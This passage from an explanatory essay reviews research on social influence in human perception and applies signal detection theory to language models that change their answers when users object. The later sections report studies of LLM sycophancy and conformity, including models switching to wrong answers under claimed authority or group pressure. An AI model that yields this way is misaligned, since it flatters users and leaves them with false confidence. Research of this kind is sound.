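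Germar and colleagues had found the opposite in 2014 and 2016, namely that other people's opinions changed the drift rate. In the 2016 study, *Social conformity is due to biased stimulus processing*, Germar, Albrecht and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that social influence increased the N1, an early response to the stimulus. They interpret this increase as extra attention. They found biased processing even on trials where people didn't conform. People who give their own answer may therefore still have been influenced, which a switch rate would miss.

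Toelch and colleagues suggest the results differ because the other players in the earlier studies were right only at chance level, so their choices carried no information. This explanation isn't very convincing. In Toelch and colleagues' own experiment, both arrows were right on 40% of trials and both wrong on 30%, so when the arrows agreed, they were right only 57% of the time. By comparison, two independent players who are each right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time when they agree. Participants also got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how accurate the arrows were.

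Large, Pellicano and colleagues (2019) found both patterns in a single experiment, reported in *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*. They tested 125 neurotypical and 30 autistic children aged 6 to 14. Each child watched a short video of another child or an adult saying that a cylinder would spin left or right, then judged which way it was spinning. The cylinder appeared at seven signal strengths, ranging from clearly spinning left, through fully ambiguous, to clearly spinning right.

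Neurotypical children under 12 did not consistently lean towards the advice, but those aged 12 to 14 followed it strongly at almost every signal strength. Cancelling the difference between "left" and "right" advice required changing the cylinder's signal by 42% of the strongest signal used. In the 12 to 14 group, the advice changed the drift rate and left the starting point about neutral. In the younger children and the autistic children, it moved the starting point but had no consistent effect on drift. The estimates for the youngest are hard to interpret because their starting points leaned towards the advice, while their answers on the ambiguous cylinder tended to go against it.

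Sensitivity also fell, as both the autistic children and the neurotypical children matched with them needed a larger signal to judge the cylinder reliably with advice than without it. Large and colleagues think this shows that the children couldn't pick out the useful advice. At ages 12 to 14, the autistic children, who were less influenced by the advice, outperformed the neurotypical ones.

Another person's opinions can also affect perceptual judgements weeks later. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, showed adults dot patterns that ranged from radial, like the spokes of a wheel, to concentric, like ripples. People naturally placed the boundary between the two near the midpoint of 45 degrees. During 90 minutes of training, each saw answers that supposedly came from a partner in the next room, but that a program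 generated using a boundary of 60 degrees. Afterwards, the average boundary had moved from 46.5 to 56.2 degrees, and sensitivity had not changed. Six weeks later, the 17 people who returned still had a boundary of about 56 degrees.

These participants were no longer answering in front of a partner, so they weren't just being polite. But they may have learned a new use of the word "concentric" without seeing the patterns any differently. To test this, Zhan and colleagues first gave another group up to 3,600 practice trials with feedback based on the 45-degree boundary. Partners still moved that group's boundary by 5.6 degrees, compared with 9.8 in the main experiment. Unclear definitions may explain part of the original shift, but probably not all of it. Social pressure also seems to have contributed, because people who received the same kind of answers without a live partner moved by only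 4.9 degrees.

The training also allowed a direct test of whether people defer more when they are unsure. On each trial, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, saw the partner's answer, then judged a second pattern at the same angle. Participants were more likely to switch answers after disagreement than after agreement, by 29 percentage points when their confidence was high and 40 points when it was low. This comparison helps to remove the switches that an unsure person would make anyway. The researchers measured confidence but didn't manipulate it, so people who tend to be unsure may also differ in other ways.

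Zhan and colleagues conclude that partners mainly affected perception, because the partners' answers changed the drift rate more than the starting point. This difference was clear in the experiment with the biased partner, but the two effects were about equal with an unbiased partner. A change in drift rate also does not prove that people saw something different. *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* (2024), a study of colour judgements, notes that several experiments found social information entering a decision gradually. Someone who keeps another's opinion in mind while looking, and repeatedly adds it to the evidence for a choice, would show a changed drift rate even if their vision were unaffected.

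Giving advice more weight the longer one looks can be sensible when difficulty varies from trial to trial, because a decision that is taking a long time is probably a hard one. Large and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both mixed easy and hard stimuli, whereas Toelch and colleagues kept difficulty constant for each person. This difference might explain some of the disagreement between the studies, though not why children of different ages responded differently to the same cylinders.

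Signal detection theory has a similar ambiguity. The theory locates the criterion only relative to the evidence, as *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) points out. If an opinion made every digit look slightly more like an 8, the hits and false alarms would be the same as if the observer had lowered his criterion, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which happened.

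### Does the theory fit language models?

Signal detection theory can be easier to apply to a language model than to a person. If researchers have access to the model's token probabilities, they can compare the probabilities of "3" and "8" instead of inferring the strength of the evidence from errors. The drift-diffusion model is harder to apply, because a language model that answers in one word has no response time like a person's. The studies below all use text and apply only signal detection theory, and none includes a user's opinion about the answer.

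A stated base rate is the closest thing to a user's opinion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open models, each before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Some prompts added that 20% of the texts in the study were by AI, and others that 80% were. The stated rate should change the models' criterion but not their sensitivity. A statement that 80% of the texts are by AI should also carry as much weight as the answer "AI" from a user who is right 80% of the time, since both add the same amount to even log-odds.

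The prediction was roughly right. Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. The criterion, c, changed by 1.19 on average, whereas d′ changed by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Some of the changes in d′ were statistically reliable, so the stated share did not affect only the criterion.

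The models often shifted their judgements by too little or too much. Ideally, changing the stated base rate from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds by 2.77. Models without post-training shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, up to about four times the ideal amount. This is partly because post-training made the models' log-odds more extreme in general, for the texts as well as for the base rate. The wording also affected the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point and not as a rule that every sensible judge must follow, because a stated base rate may be untrustworthy or become outdated.

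If post-trained models gave a user's claim as much extra weight as a statistic about a study, they would capitulate. But such a statistic is not an opinion, and most of these models were poor at the task. Several rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which gives a negative d′. A shifted criterion can't make d′ negative, because it affects all texts alike.

Models also differ in their criteria before anyone tries to influence them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models deciding when to use a software tool. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 65%, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

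To compare criteria across models, Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a test of 1,880 yes/no questions about physical situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice when a room is very dry, or when it is dangerously wet. A fixed rule scores each question by how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. The researchers plotted how often a model answered "yes" against this score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which the model says "yes" half the time measures its criterion.

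They tested 44 open models. Within a family, larger models were generally more sensitive, but size did not determine a model's criterion, meaning how readily it says "yes". Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had the same number of parameters, yet one was reluctant to say "yes" and the other said it too readily. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well, 18 were reluctant to say "yes", in some cases because they preferred the word "no" whatever the question. A model's answer to "Isn't that an 8?" may therefore partly reflect its criterion, separate from any tendency to defer to the user.

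Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion directly. They altered a model's internal activations to make it more likely to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. This moved the criterion in four models without a significant change in sensitivity, so one can change without the other in language models, much as the theory assumes. The answers fitted the idea of graded evidence less well, because models said "yes" about as often when a tool would help a little as when it would help a lot. A model that behaved this way with images would have trouble giving a user's claim more weight as the image became less clear.

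In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models factual questions, for 168,000 trials in total, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. He expected temperature to act like a change in payoffs, which moves a person's criterion but not their sensitivity. Temperature changed both in the models. One reason is that a person judges the same stimulus whatever their criterion, whereas changing the temperature can change the answer that the model produces and the researcher scores.

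A prompt that told models to be conservative barely moved the criterion, reduced sensitivity, and made the two chat models refuse 8% to 11% of questions. The two evidence distributions had unequal widths, which would have made the simple formula for d′ inaccurate, so Cacioli used a version that allows for this.

He also defined the "signal" differently from the house-number example, as the model's own answer being correct, and used the probability the model gave to that answer as the evidence. Sensitivity in his analysis therefore measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to the AUROC described earlier than to the ability to tell a 3 from an 8. This may be why he found that post-training mostly moved the criterion in the one pair of models he could compare, while Laubrock found that it reduced sensitivity on average.

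*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) identifies a related problem with open questions, where a model can give any answer and the theory has no fixed pair of alternatives to compare. To apply the theory to disputed photographs, a researcher should therefore restrict the choice to two answers, such as "3" or "8", and have the user claim each answer on images of 3s and on images of 8s.

### When a shifted criterion is justified

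Even a clean measurement of this kind would not show that a model had capitulated. When a reliable user says "8", the digit is more likely to be an 8, so an ideal observer accepts weaker visual evidence for that answer. Its criterion moves while its sensitivity stays the same, as in the second row of the table above. That shift to −0.5 would be right for a user who is correct about 73% of the time, and excessive for one who is guessing. A loss of sensitivity isn't deference, but it is easier to judge, because hearing an opinion never makes an ideal observer worse at telling the digits apart.

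Some definitions of sycophancy ignore this difference. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic if an authority's assertion changes its answers at all while the question and the supplied evidence stay the same. This definition is reasonable when the supplied evidence settles the question or the authority knows nothing more. But when the photograph is blurred and the user is standing at the door, the ideal observer would change its answer in response to what the user says, and the definition would count it as sycophantic.

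The face-matching experiment measured how far volunteers moved their criterion but, like the conformity experiments, not how far they had reason to move it. Howard and colleagues labelled each pair of faces "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time, but the volunteers didn't know this. Laubrock could compare his models with an ideal observer because his prompts stated the base rate as a number, but users who dispute an answer rarely state one.

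## How much should deference rise as the evidence weakens?

An ideal observer should defer much more often as its evidence weakens if the user still sees clearly, but only moderately more often if the user sees equally poorly. Both results follow from Bayes' rule and the signal detection model.

### The weight of a user's claim

Suppose a house number is either 3 or 8, the two are equally common, and a user says it is 8. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 8 by a ratio: how likely the user is to say "8" when the digit is an 8, divided by how likely he is to say it when the digit is a 3. If he is right with probability r on both digits, this ratio is r/(1 − r). In log-odds, the multiplication becomes an addition:

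log-odds of an answer after the claim = log-odds before ± ln(r/(1 − r))

The sign is plus if the user supports the answer and minus if the user disputes it. The formula assumes independent errors, meaning that once we know the true digit, the model's reading doesn't help us predict what the user will say.

When the user's reliability r is 0.8, their claim adds 1.39 to the log-odds of their answer, however hard the image is. The ideal observer still sides with users more often on hard images, because it switches to the user's answer exactly when r is higher than its own confidence, and its confidence is lower on those images.

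We can also express this as a shift in the criterion. Let x be the observer's reading of the digit, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, with positive values favouring 8. If the distributions are normal and equally wide, the reading is worth d′ × x in log-odds. The observer should answer "8" whenever d′x + ln(r/(1 − r)) is above zero, so the claim moves its criterion towards the user's answer by:

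ln(r/(1 − r)) / d′

When r is 0.8, the ideal shift is 0.46 for a d′ of 3, 1.39 for a d′ of 1, and 2.77 for a d′ of 0.5. The shift grows as d′ falls because each unit of x is weaker evidence, so it takes more units to outweigh the same claim.

### Private and shared uncertainty

Now suppose the digit is a 3 and the user wrongly says it is 8. With d′ at 1, the model's readings of 3s average −0.5. The claim moves the criterion to −1.39, so the ideal observer answers "8" unless its reading is at least 0.89 below that average. It therefore follows the user 81% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for other values of d′, and for a user who sees exactly as well as the model does.

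| d′ | Model's error rate alone | Follows a wrong user with r = 0.8 | Follows a wrong user who sees equally well or poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| 1 | 31% | 81% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 99% | 71% |

The third column shows private uncertainty, where the model's vision gets worse but the user's reliability, r, stays at 0.80. The fourth shows shared uncertainty, where r falls from 0.93 to 0.69 to 0.60 as the image gets worse. The fourth column starts higher because a user who sees a sharp image as well as the model does is right 93% of the time.

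Following a wrong user 81% of the time isn't necessarily a serious fault, because the model can't tell which users are wrong. With d′ at 1 and r at 0.8, the same policy follows correct users 97% of the time, and the observer gets 81% of all digits right, compared with 69% if it ignored the user.

Some of the agreement in the table isn't deference, because the model would sometimes have misread the 3 as an 8 anyway. If we count only trials on which it first answered "3", the ideal switch rate after a wrong objection rises from 9% to 73% to 99% under private uncertainty. Under shared uncertainty, it rises from 21% to 45% to 51%, and it stays below 60% however bad the photograph gets. The ideal criterion shift barely changes when uncertainty is shared (0.88, 0.81 and 0.80), because the user's claim loses value about as fast as the model's own reading does.

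Many real cases will fall between private and shared uncertainty, because a person may read a blurred digit less accurately than a sharp one but still more accurately than the model.

The model also needs a good estimate of r. Suppose d′ is 1 and the model assumes r is 0.8 when it is really 0.6. The model will then get 66% of digits right, compared with 69% if it ignored the user and 71% if it used the correct r. A model that doesn't know whether the user is looking at the door or at the same blurred photograph could easily make this mistake.

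### When the simple formula needs adjusting

Two viewers of the same photograph don't make fully independent errors, because a smear that makes a 3 look like an 8 can fool both. Suppose the model reads 90% of house numbers correctly and the user reads 80%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of photographs, and the user is right in 31% of those disputes. If the user also misreads half of the photographs that the model misreads, he is right in only 25% of disputes, so the model should give his objection less weight. If the user is instead the one who reads 90% correctly and the model reads 80%, the same number of shared errors raises the user's share of correct objections from 69% to 75%.

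Shared errors always make agreement less valuable. In this example, an answer both parties agree on is right 97% of the time if their errors are independent and 94% if they overlap. The same applies to the three unsure judges who might sway a doubtful person. If each is right 60% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 77% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% when they always make the same errors.

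A user who checks every answer but comments only when he disagrees gives the model as much information as one who always comments, because his silence means he agrees. But a developer could get r wrong by looking only at objections. In the example with independent errors, users are right in 31% of their objections. That figure already reflects the model's own accuracy, so putting 0.31 into the formula would count that accuracy twice and wrongly treat an objection as evidence for the model's answer. The right value is 0.8, the reliability of the user's reading.

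The user's choice of when to comment can change r. If he speaks up only when he is sure, his objections are more reliable than his average reading. If he sometimes objects just to test the model, they are less reliable.

If the user lives in the house, his knowledge of the number doesn't depend on the image, so blur affects only the model, and the model should follow the steep rise in the third column. The model usually can't confirm that he lives there, but it can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks that 90% of people who say "I live here" are telling the truth and know the number 99% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. Then r is about 0.95.

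The formula gives the probability of each answer, but the best answer also depends on how harmful each error would be. If a blurred medicine label says to take either 3 or 8 drops, and wrongly answering 8 would be nine times as harmful as wrongly answering 3, the model should answer 8 only if the probability of 8 is above 0.9. Suppose the model initially gives 3 a probability of 0.6, and a user with r = 0.8 says 8. The probability of 8 then rises from 0.4 to 0.73. Although 8 is now more likely, the model should still answer 3 if it has to choose one. An experimenter who counted only switches would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the user.

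### Pairs who share their confidence

So far, the user has given only a digit. If he also says how sure he is, the model can follow him when he is confident and give his answer less weight when he is guessing. Two independent viewers with a d′ of 1 are each right 69% of the time alone. If one gives the other only an answer, an ideal observer who combines it with their own evidence is right 74% of the time. If the viewers share all their evidence, this rises to 76%.

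In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues tested whether people could gain from sharing confidence. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes the experiment. Two partners each saw two brief displays of six striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. If they disagreed, they talked freely and made a joint decision. The researchers plotted choices against the difference in contrast, so that a steeper curve meant better performance. The pairs' curve was significantly steeper than that of the better partner alone.

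Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which partners share their confidence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* illustrates the underlying idea with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Each has an impression of how far the foot was from the line, and each impression has some amount of noise. In the confidence-sharing model, each partner communicates the size of his impression divided by its noise. If s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the partners' curves, the slope for the pair, according to *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, is:

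s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally good viewers gain 41% by working as a pair. If one viewer's slope is half the other's, the pair is only 6% better than its better member, and if it is a quarter, the pair is 12% worse. The pair breaks even when the ratio of the slopes is about 0.41. Unequal pairs do worse because they give both viewers' confidence reports equal weight, even though the weaker viewer's reports are less informative. An ideal pair would weight the reports by reliability and reach a slope of √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two viewers' slopes. This is never below the better viewer's slope.

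Going with whoever sounds surer has a similar weakness. *Does interaction matter?* found that this rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't. In discussion, people also considered how credible their partner's confidence was. Confidence can also mislead both partners at once. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes work by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it pointed to the wrong answer, so they did worse than individuals.

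These findings suggest that a user and a model could read an image better together than either alone. But the pairs in these experiments were human, and the gain depends on confidence that tracks accuracy. A model that reports 87% confidence while guessing, as the small model tested on dark food photographs did, would be very poorly suited to such a pairing.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have long debated what to believe when someone equally capable disagrees with you. Conciliationists think you should move towards the other person's opinion. Under the best-known version of their position, the Equal Weight View, that opinion should count as much as yours. Philosophers who hold steadfast views think you may keep your belief. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends the conciliatory side, which he says has been criticized so severely that someone has already written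 its "obituary".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case by Richard Feldman that closely resembles a dispute over a photograph. Two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Some philosophers argue that each is entitled to favour their own visual experience because neither can share theirs with the other. Feldman replies that the other person has private evidence too, and that both should become much less sure. The formula gives the same result because it doesn't give a reading extra weight for being one's own. If both people are equally reliable and equally sure, their evidence cancels out, and each should be 50% confident that the dean is there.

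Thomas Kelly once argued that a peer's opinion isn't evidence about the disputed question. If you have already examined the evidence, he said, counting someone's opinion based on that same evidence counts it twice. Critics reply that when a forensic expert says the evidence points to guilt, you also learn how a reliable judge assesses it. For perception, how much a second opinion adds depends on how independent the errors are. Two people who read the same blurred digit differently each contribute some information of their own, but if their errors were always identical, a second reading would add nothing, as Kelly claimed.

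Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position. She argues that you should move toward the other person's view in ordinary disputes, but hardly at all when your belief was very well justified to begin with. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, on her view you should conclude that something is wrong with him. Critics object that this lets you use the dispute itself to discredit the other person.

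A calculation supports Lackey here. Suppose a model assigns a 99.9% probability to a sharp digit being a 3. It also assigns a 90% probability to the user being sincere, in which case he is right 95% of the time, and a 10% probability to his testing the model with random answers. If he says "8", the probability of a 3 should stay at about 99%, and the probability that he is testing the model should rise from 10% to 52%. The model should not then discount this claim again, because the calculation already includes the chance that he isn't sincere, but it should trust his next claim less.

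High confidence doesn't always justify standing firm, though. David Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets in which you check a friend's numbers and find that he has lost. He checks them too and says he has won. You had excellent reason to expect him to lose, yet you should take him seriously because people rarely mistake a losing ticket for the winning one. The formula for two options misses this because it assumes that every error leads to the same wrong answer. If a user is choosing among ten digits, is right 80% of the time, and spreads his errors evenly, his "8" has a weight of ln 36, or 3.58, against a 3, compared with 1.39 under the two-option formula. In practice, people who misread a blurred 3 probably choose 8 more often than 1, so the true weight should be between the two.

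### The user who wants a second opinion

All of this concerns what the model should believe. This doesn't mean the model should simply tell the user its updated belief, because the user may be asking for a view that doesn't depend on his own.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that the digit is 8, and that he is calibrated, so r is also 0.8. The model's own reading favours 3 with a probability of 0.6, which should lower the user's confidence in 8 to 73%. The model does this calculation correctly and tells him, "It's an 8, and I'm 73% sure." He treats this as independent support and combines it with his own 80%. This counts his opinion twice and raises his confidence to 91%, when the model's reading should have lowered it.

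His overconfidence can grow if they continue. If he now reports that he is 91% sure, and the model treats this as new evidence, it will reply that it is 88% sure the digit is an 8. Combining that with his own belief makes him nearly 99% sure, even though the same photograph still looks slightly more like a 3.

The user could avoid the false confidence by realising that the model's answer already takes his into account, but he still wouldn't get much of a second opinion. With d′ at 0.5 and r at 0.8, the ideal observer agrees with the user more than 99% of the time whether he is right or wrong, so its agreement should leave his confidence at 80%. The model's opinion is least useful to him when the model is most uncertain, which is also when it should defer most according to the formula.

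Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a related problem can mislead a perfectly rational user. Their user forms a hypothesis h\* from some initial data d₀ and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with data from the real world, and after enough of these replies the user would find the truth, if it was among his hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot instead generates data that would be typical if h\* were true. The user mistakes these for independent observations and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses he might have stated and the data he might receive, his belief in any hypothesis h doesn't change:

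E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here d₁ is the chatbot's reply. A large group of such users would get no closer to the truth on average, but each user who keeps receiving examples based on his own hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. This happens even if he has no bias of his own and no wish to be right.

The researchers tested this with 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave each person further sequences that fitted the true rule. For some participants, the researchers told it to choose sequences that also fitted the person's guess. Others got sequences that didn't fit their guess, random even numbers, or the model's default output.

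| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot produced about the same result as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% found the rule. This suggests that the choice of evidence did more harm than flattery did. People who saw random examples became much less confident, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% of them hadn't found the rule.

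The experiment doesn't test the house-number case directly. The chatbots supplied examples, whereas a model that defers about an image supplies an opinion that already includes the user's. The task was also abstract, with little at stake. But in both cases the user makes the same mistake of treating information that depends on his own view as independent. Batista and Griffiths mention second opinions as a case where sycophancy could deprive users of the independent perspective they want. The objection is stronger given the arithmetic above, because even a model that updates rationally, and so isn't sycophantic, can have this effect.

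### Reporting the reading and the conclusion separately

A model can avoid much of this problem by giving the user both its estimate from the image alone and its conclusion after considering the user's reading. It might report that the photograph alone looks slightly more like a 3, at about 60%, but that an 8 is more likely if the user's readings are right about 80% of the time. The user can then combine the 60% with his own belief, which gives about a 73% chance of an 8, or use the model's conclusion without counting his own belief again.

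Separate reports also help in a case where an independent answer alone wouldn't. With d′ at 1 and r at 0.8, a user who hears only that the model read "3" should drop to 64% confidence in 8, so he would never change his answer. If the model also gives its confidence, he can switch when that confidence is very high, which raises his accuracy from 80% to 81%. The gain is small because this model reads digits much less accurately than he does.

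This reply assumes that the model can still separate its own reading of the image from the user's claim. People often can't do this, and in the eyewitness studies many participants later believed they had seen details they had only heard from a partner. If the model answered before the user objected, its first answer is on record and the objection can't have influenced it. But if the user began by asking, "That's an 8, isn't it?", there is no such record. A developer could then run the image through the model again without the user's claim, which is more reliable than asking the model to ignore it.

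The separate report is also only as good as the model's calibration. Users may overlook the distinction, especially if the model puts its conclusion first. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searching online didn't notice or correct for the bias that their own search terms had introduced into the results. Users might be as slow to notice that a model's conclusion contains their own opinion.

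Some tasks allow only one answer. A model filling in an address form has to choose one digit to enter, and it should base that choice on the updated probability and how serious each possible error would be.

Asking for a clearer image can be better than either deferring or standing firm, because it adds evidence. If a new photograph raises d′ from 1 to 3, the model's error rate falls from 31% to 7% without the user's help, and from 19% to 5% with help from a user whose r is 0.8. This works best when blur is the problem. A second photograph won't do much if the model confuses digits even in sharp images, and the user can't take one if the sign is no longer there.

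The model can also ask how the user knows. If he answers, "I'm standing at the door," r might rise from 0.6 to 0.95, which would give his claim about seven times the weight. Asking takes one message and will often settle the dispute. Asking about every image would be tedious, so it makes most sense when the model's answer matters and could change depending on how reliable the user is likely to be.

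### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Instructions often don't explicitly address a dispute over a blurred digit.

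Several of the principles favour separate reports. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. A model that says "8" without mentioning that it is relying on the user's word falls short of this. Under the Spec, models should also approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume he wants one just because it thinks he would like to hear it. It therefore shouldn't agree just to please him, though it can still treat his claim as evidence.

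OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already recommended expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the updated version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The new text he quotes warns against both optimising for immediate approval and replacing the user's judgement with the model's. None of these principles sets a value for r, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

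The Spec gives users a great deal of authority over what the model does, which is different from authority over what a photograph shows. If a user tells the model to enter 8 on a form, the model can enter it and mention that the digit looks more like a 3. This isn't deference in the sense used here, because the model followed an instruction without changing its answer about the image.

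## Do language models yield more when they are unsure?

Most language models yield more when they are unsure, but the increase ranges from almost nothing to 70 percentage points, and a few models hardly yield however unsure they are. This evidence comes from experiments with text questions, which have been much larger than those with images.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to report that models yield more when they are unsure. They showed small models a question along with the answers of several supposed participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The models tended to conform on questions they had been less confident about when answering alone. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

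### Entropy and the switch rate

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues measured the relationship more directly with a method called MUSE. They took about 3,200 ten-option questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business, and reduced each to the right answer and three randomly chosen wrong ones. They asked each of six open models every question 100 times. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model, cost more to run, so they asked it 300 questions per task, 50 times each. With four options, the entropy of the answers, H, is at most 2 bits.

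The researchers then offered the model a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to make a final choice between its first answer and the new option.

| Average switch rate over seven models | H = 0 | H above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B's switch rate rose the most, from 7% on economics questions where its entropy was zero to 77% on those where it was uncertain. However, its overall switch rate of 9.9% implies that it was uncertain on only about 4% of the economics questions, or roughly 35 of them, so about two-thirds of its switches came from questions where its entropy was zero. Olmo 3.1 32B switched on about 5% of business questions whether it was uncertain or not. The increase could also vary by task for the same model. GPT-5.4's switch rate rose from 14%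 to 30% on business questions, but only from 17% to 18% on diagnosis.

### Is switching at zero entropy pure sycophancy?

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and compare it to normative influence. They attribute switching at higher entropy to uncertainty and compare it to informational influence. On this reading, earlier studies overstated sycophancy by counting every switch as sycophancy. For example, Mistral 3.2 24B switched on 19.8% of all economics questions but on 13.5% of those where its entropy was zero.

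Separating confident answers from unsure ones is right, but the labels are too strong. A model that gives the same answer 100 times could still have about a 3% chance of giving a different one, or about 6% if it was sampled only 50 times. More importantly, the repeated answer may be one of the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

The entropy also covers only the first four options, not the one the model is later asked to consider, so H = 0 means that the model always chose the same answer over three particular alternatives. If it had seen all five options from the start, it might have chosen the fifth 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues didn't run this control, so we don't know how many of the switches the user influenced.

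The main prompt was also only a request to consider the new option. A model could take this as a hint, as a pupil might if a teacher asked, "Have you thought about E?", or it could simply rate the new option higher.

A second experiment suggests that the merits of the suggested option do matter. The researchers ranked the wrong answers to each question by how often the model chose them when it could see all ten options. Models switched more often when the suggested option was the most popular wrong answer than when it was a random or unpopular one, even at zero entropy. If models switched only to agree with the user, the quality of the suggestion shouldn't have made much difference.

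Switching under uncertainty isn't necessarily justified either. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.59, B 0.40 and the new option E 0.01. A user who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the other options, says the answer is E. By Bayes' rule, the probability of E rises to only 9%, while A remains the most likely at 54%. The probability of E would also have risen to 9% if the model had given A 0.99 and E 0.01, so uncertainty between A and B is not much of a reason to accept E.

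If a model instead gives all five options a probability of 20%, the same claim raises its probability for E to 70%, so it should switch. Entropy is well above zero both for this model and for the one split between A and B, so a switch rate that rises with entropy could be about right or far too steep. Llama's 77% switch rate on uncertain economics questions could also be about right or far too high, depending on how much probability it gave the new options.

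### Claimed expertise

Guo and colleagues also varied how the user made the suggestion. An assertive user said he believed the new option was correct. An authoritative message said that an attending physician, or a panel of senior economists, had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally yielded more as the claimed expertise increased. On economics, authority made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more even at zero entropy, but it mainly affected GPT-5.4 when entropy was high.

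GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to an ideal observer's, because a better source should change the answer most often when the model's own evidence is weak. The other pattern isn't clearly wrong, because a panel of senior economists may well know more than a small model that keeps giving the same answer.

The researchers conclude that a tool for doctors should yield more readily than a tool for patients, because patients generally lack medical expertise. This follows if doctors' claims are more reliable, but reliability also depends on the claim. A patient may be a poor source on which drug is likely to work, but he is an excellent one on where it hurts or which pills he took this morning.

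### How plausible the suggested answer is

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) reports an Asch-style experiment that includes the comparison MUSE lacks. The experiment first recorded how often a model chose an answer on its own, and then how often it chose that answer after being told that others had.

The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten sentences with a missing word, such as "the surgeon remained ____ throughout the long operation". Each model filled in each blank 100 times. The researchers then wrote multiple-choice questions offering the model's favourite word, another word and two fillers. The other word was either one the model had written at least 5% of the time or one it had never written. They sorted the never-written words by whether the resulting sentence was near,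 medium or far in meaning from the sentence with the favourite. The model answered each question 100 times alone, and 100 times after seeing a list of other participants who had supposedly all chosen whichever of the two words the model chose less often.

| Word paired with the favourite | Average shift towards the group's word, ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model also writes | 49 points |
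| Never written, near meaning | 30 points |
| Never written, medium meaning | 24 points |
| Never written, far meaning | 0 points |

A single participant produced a shift of 22 points towards words the model also writes. The shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then levelled off. With ten participants, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

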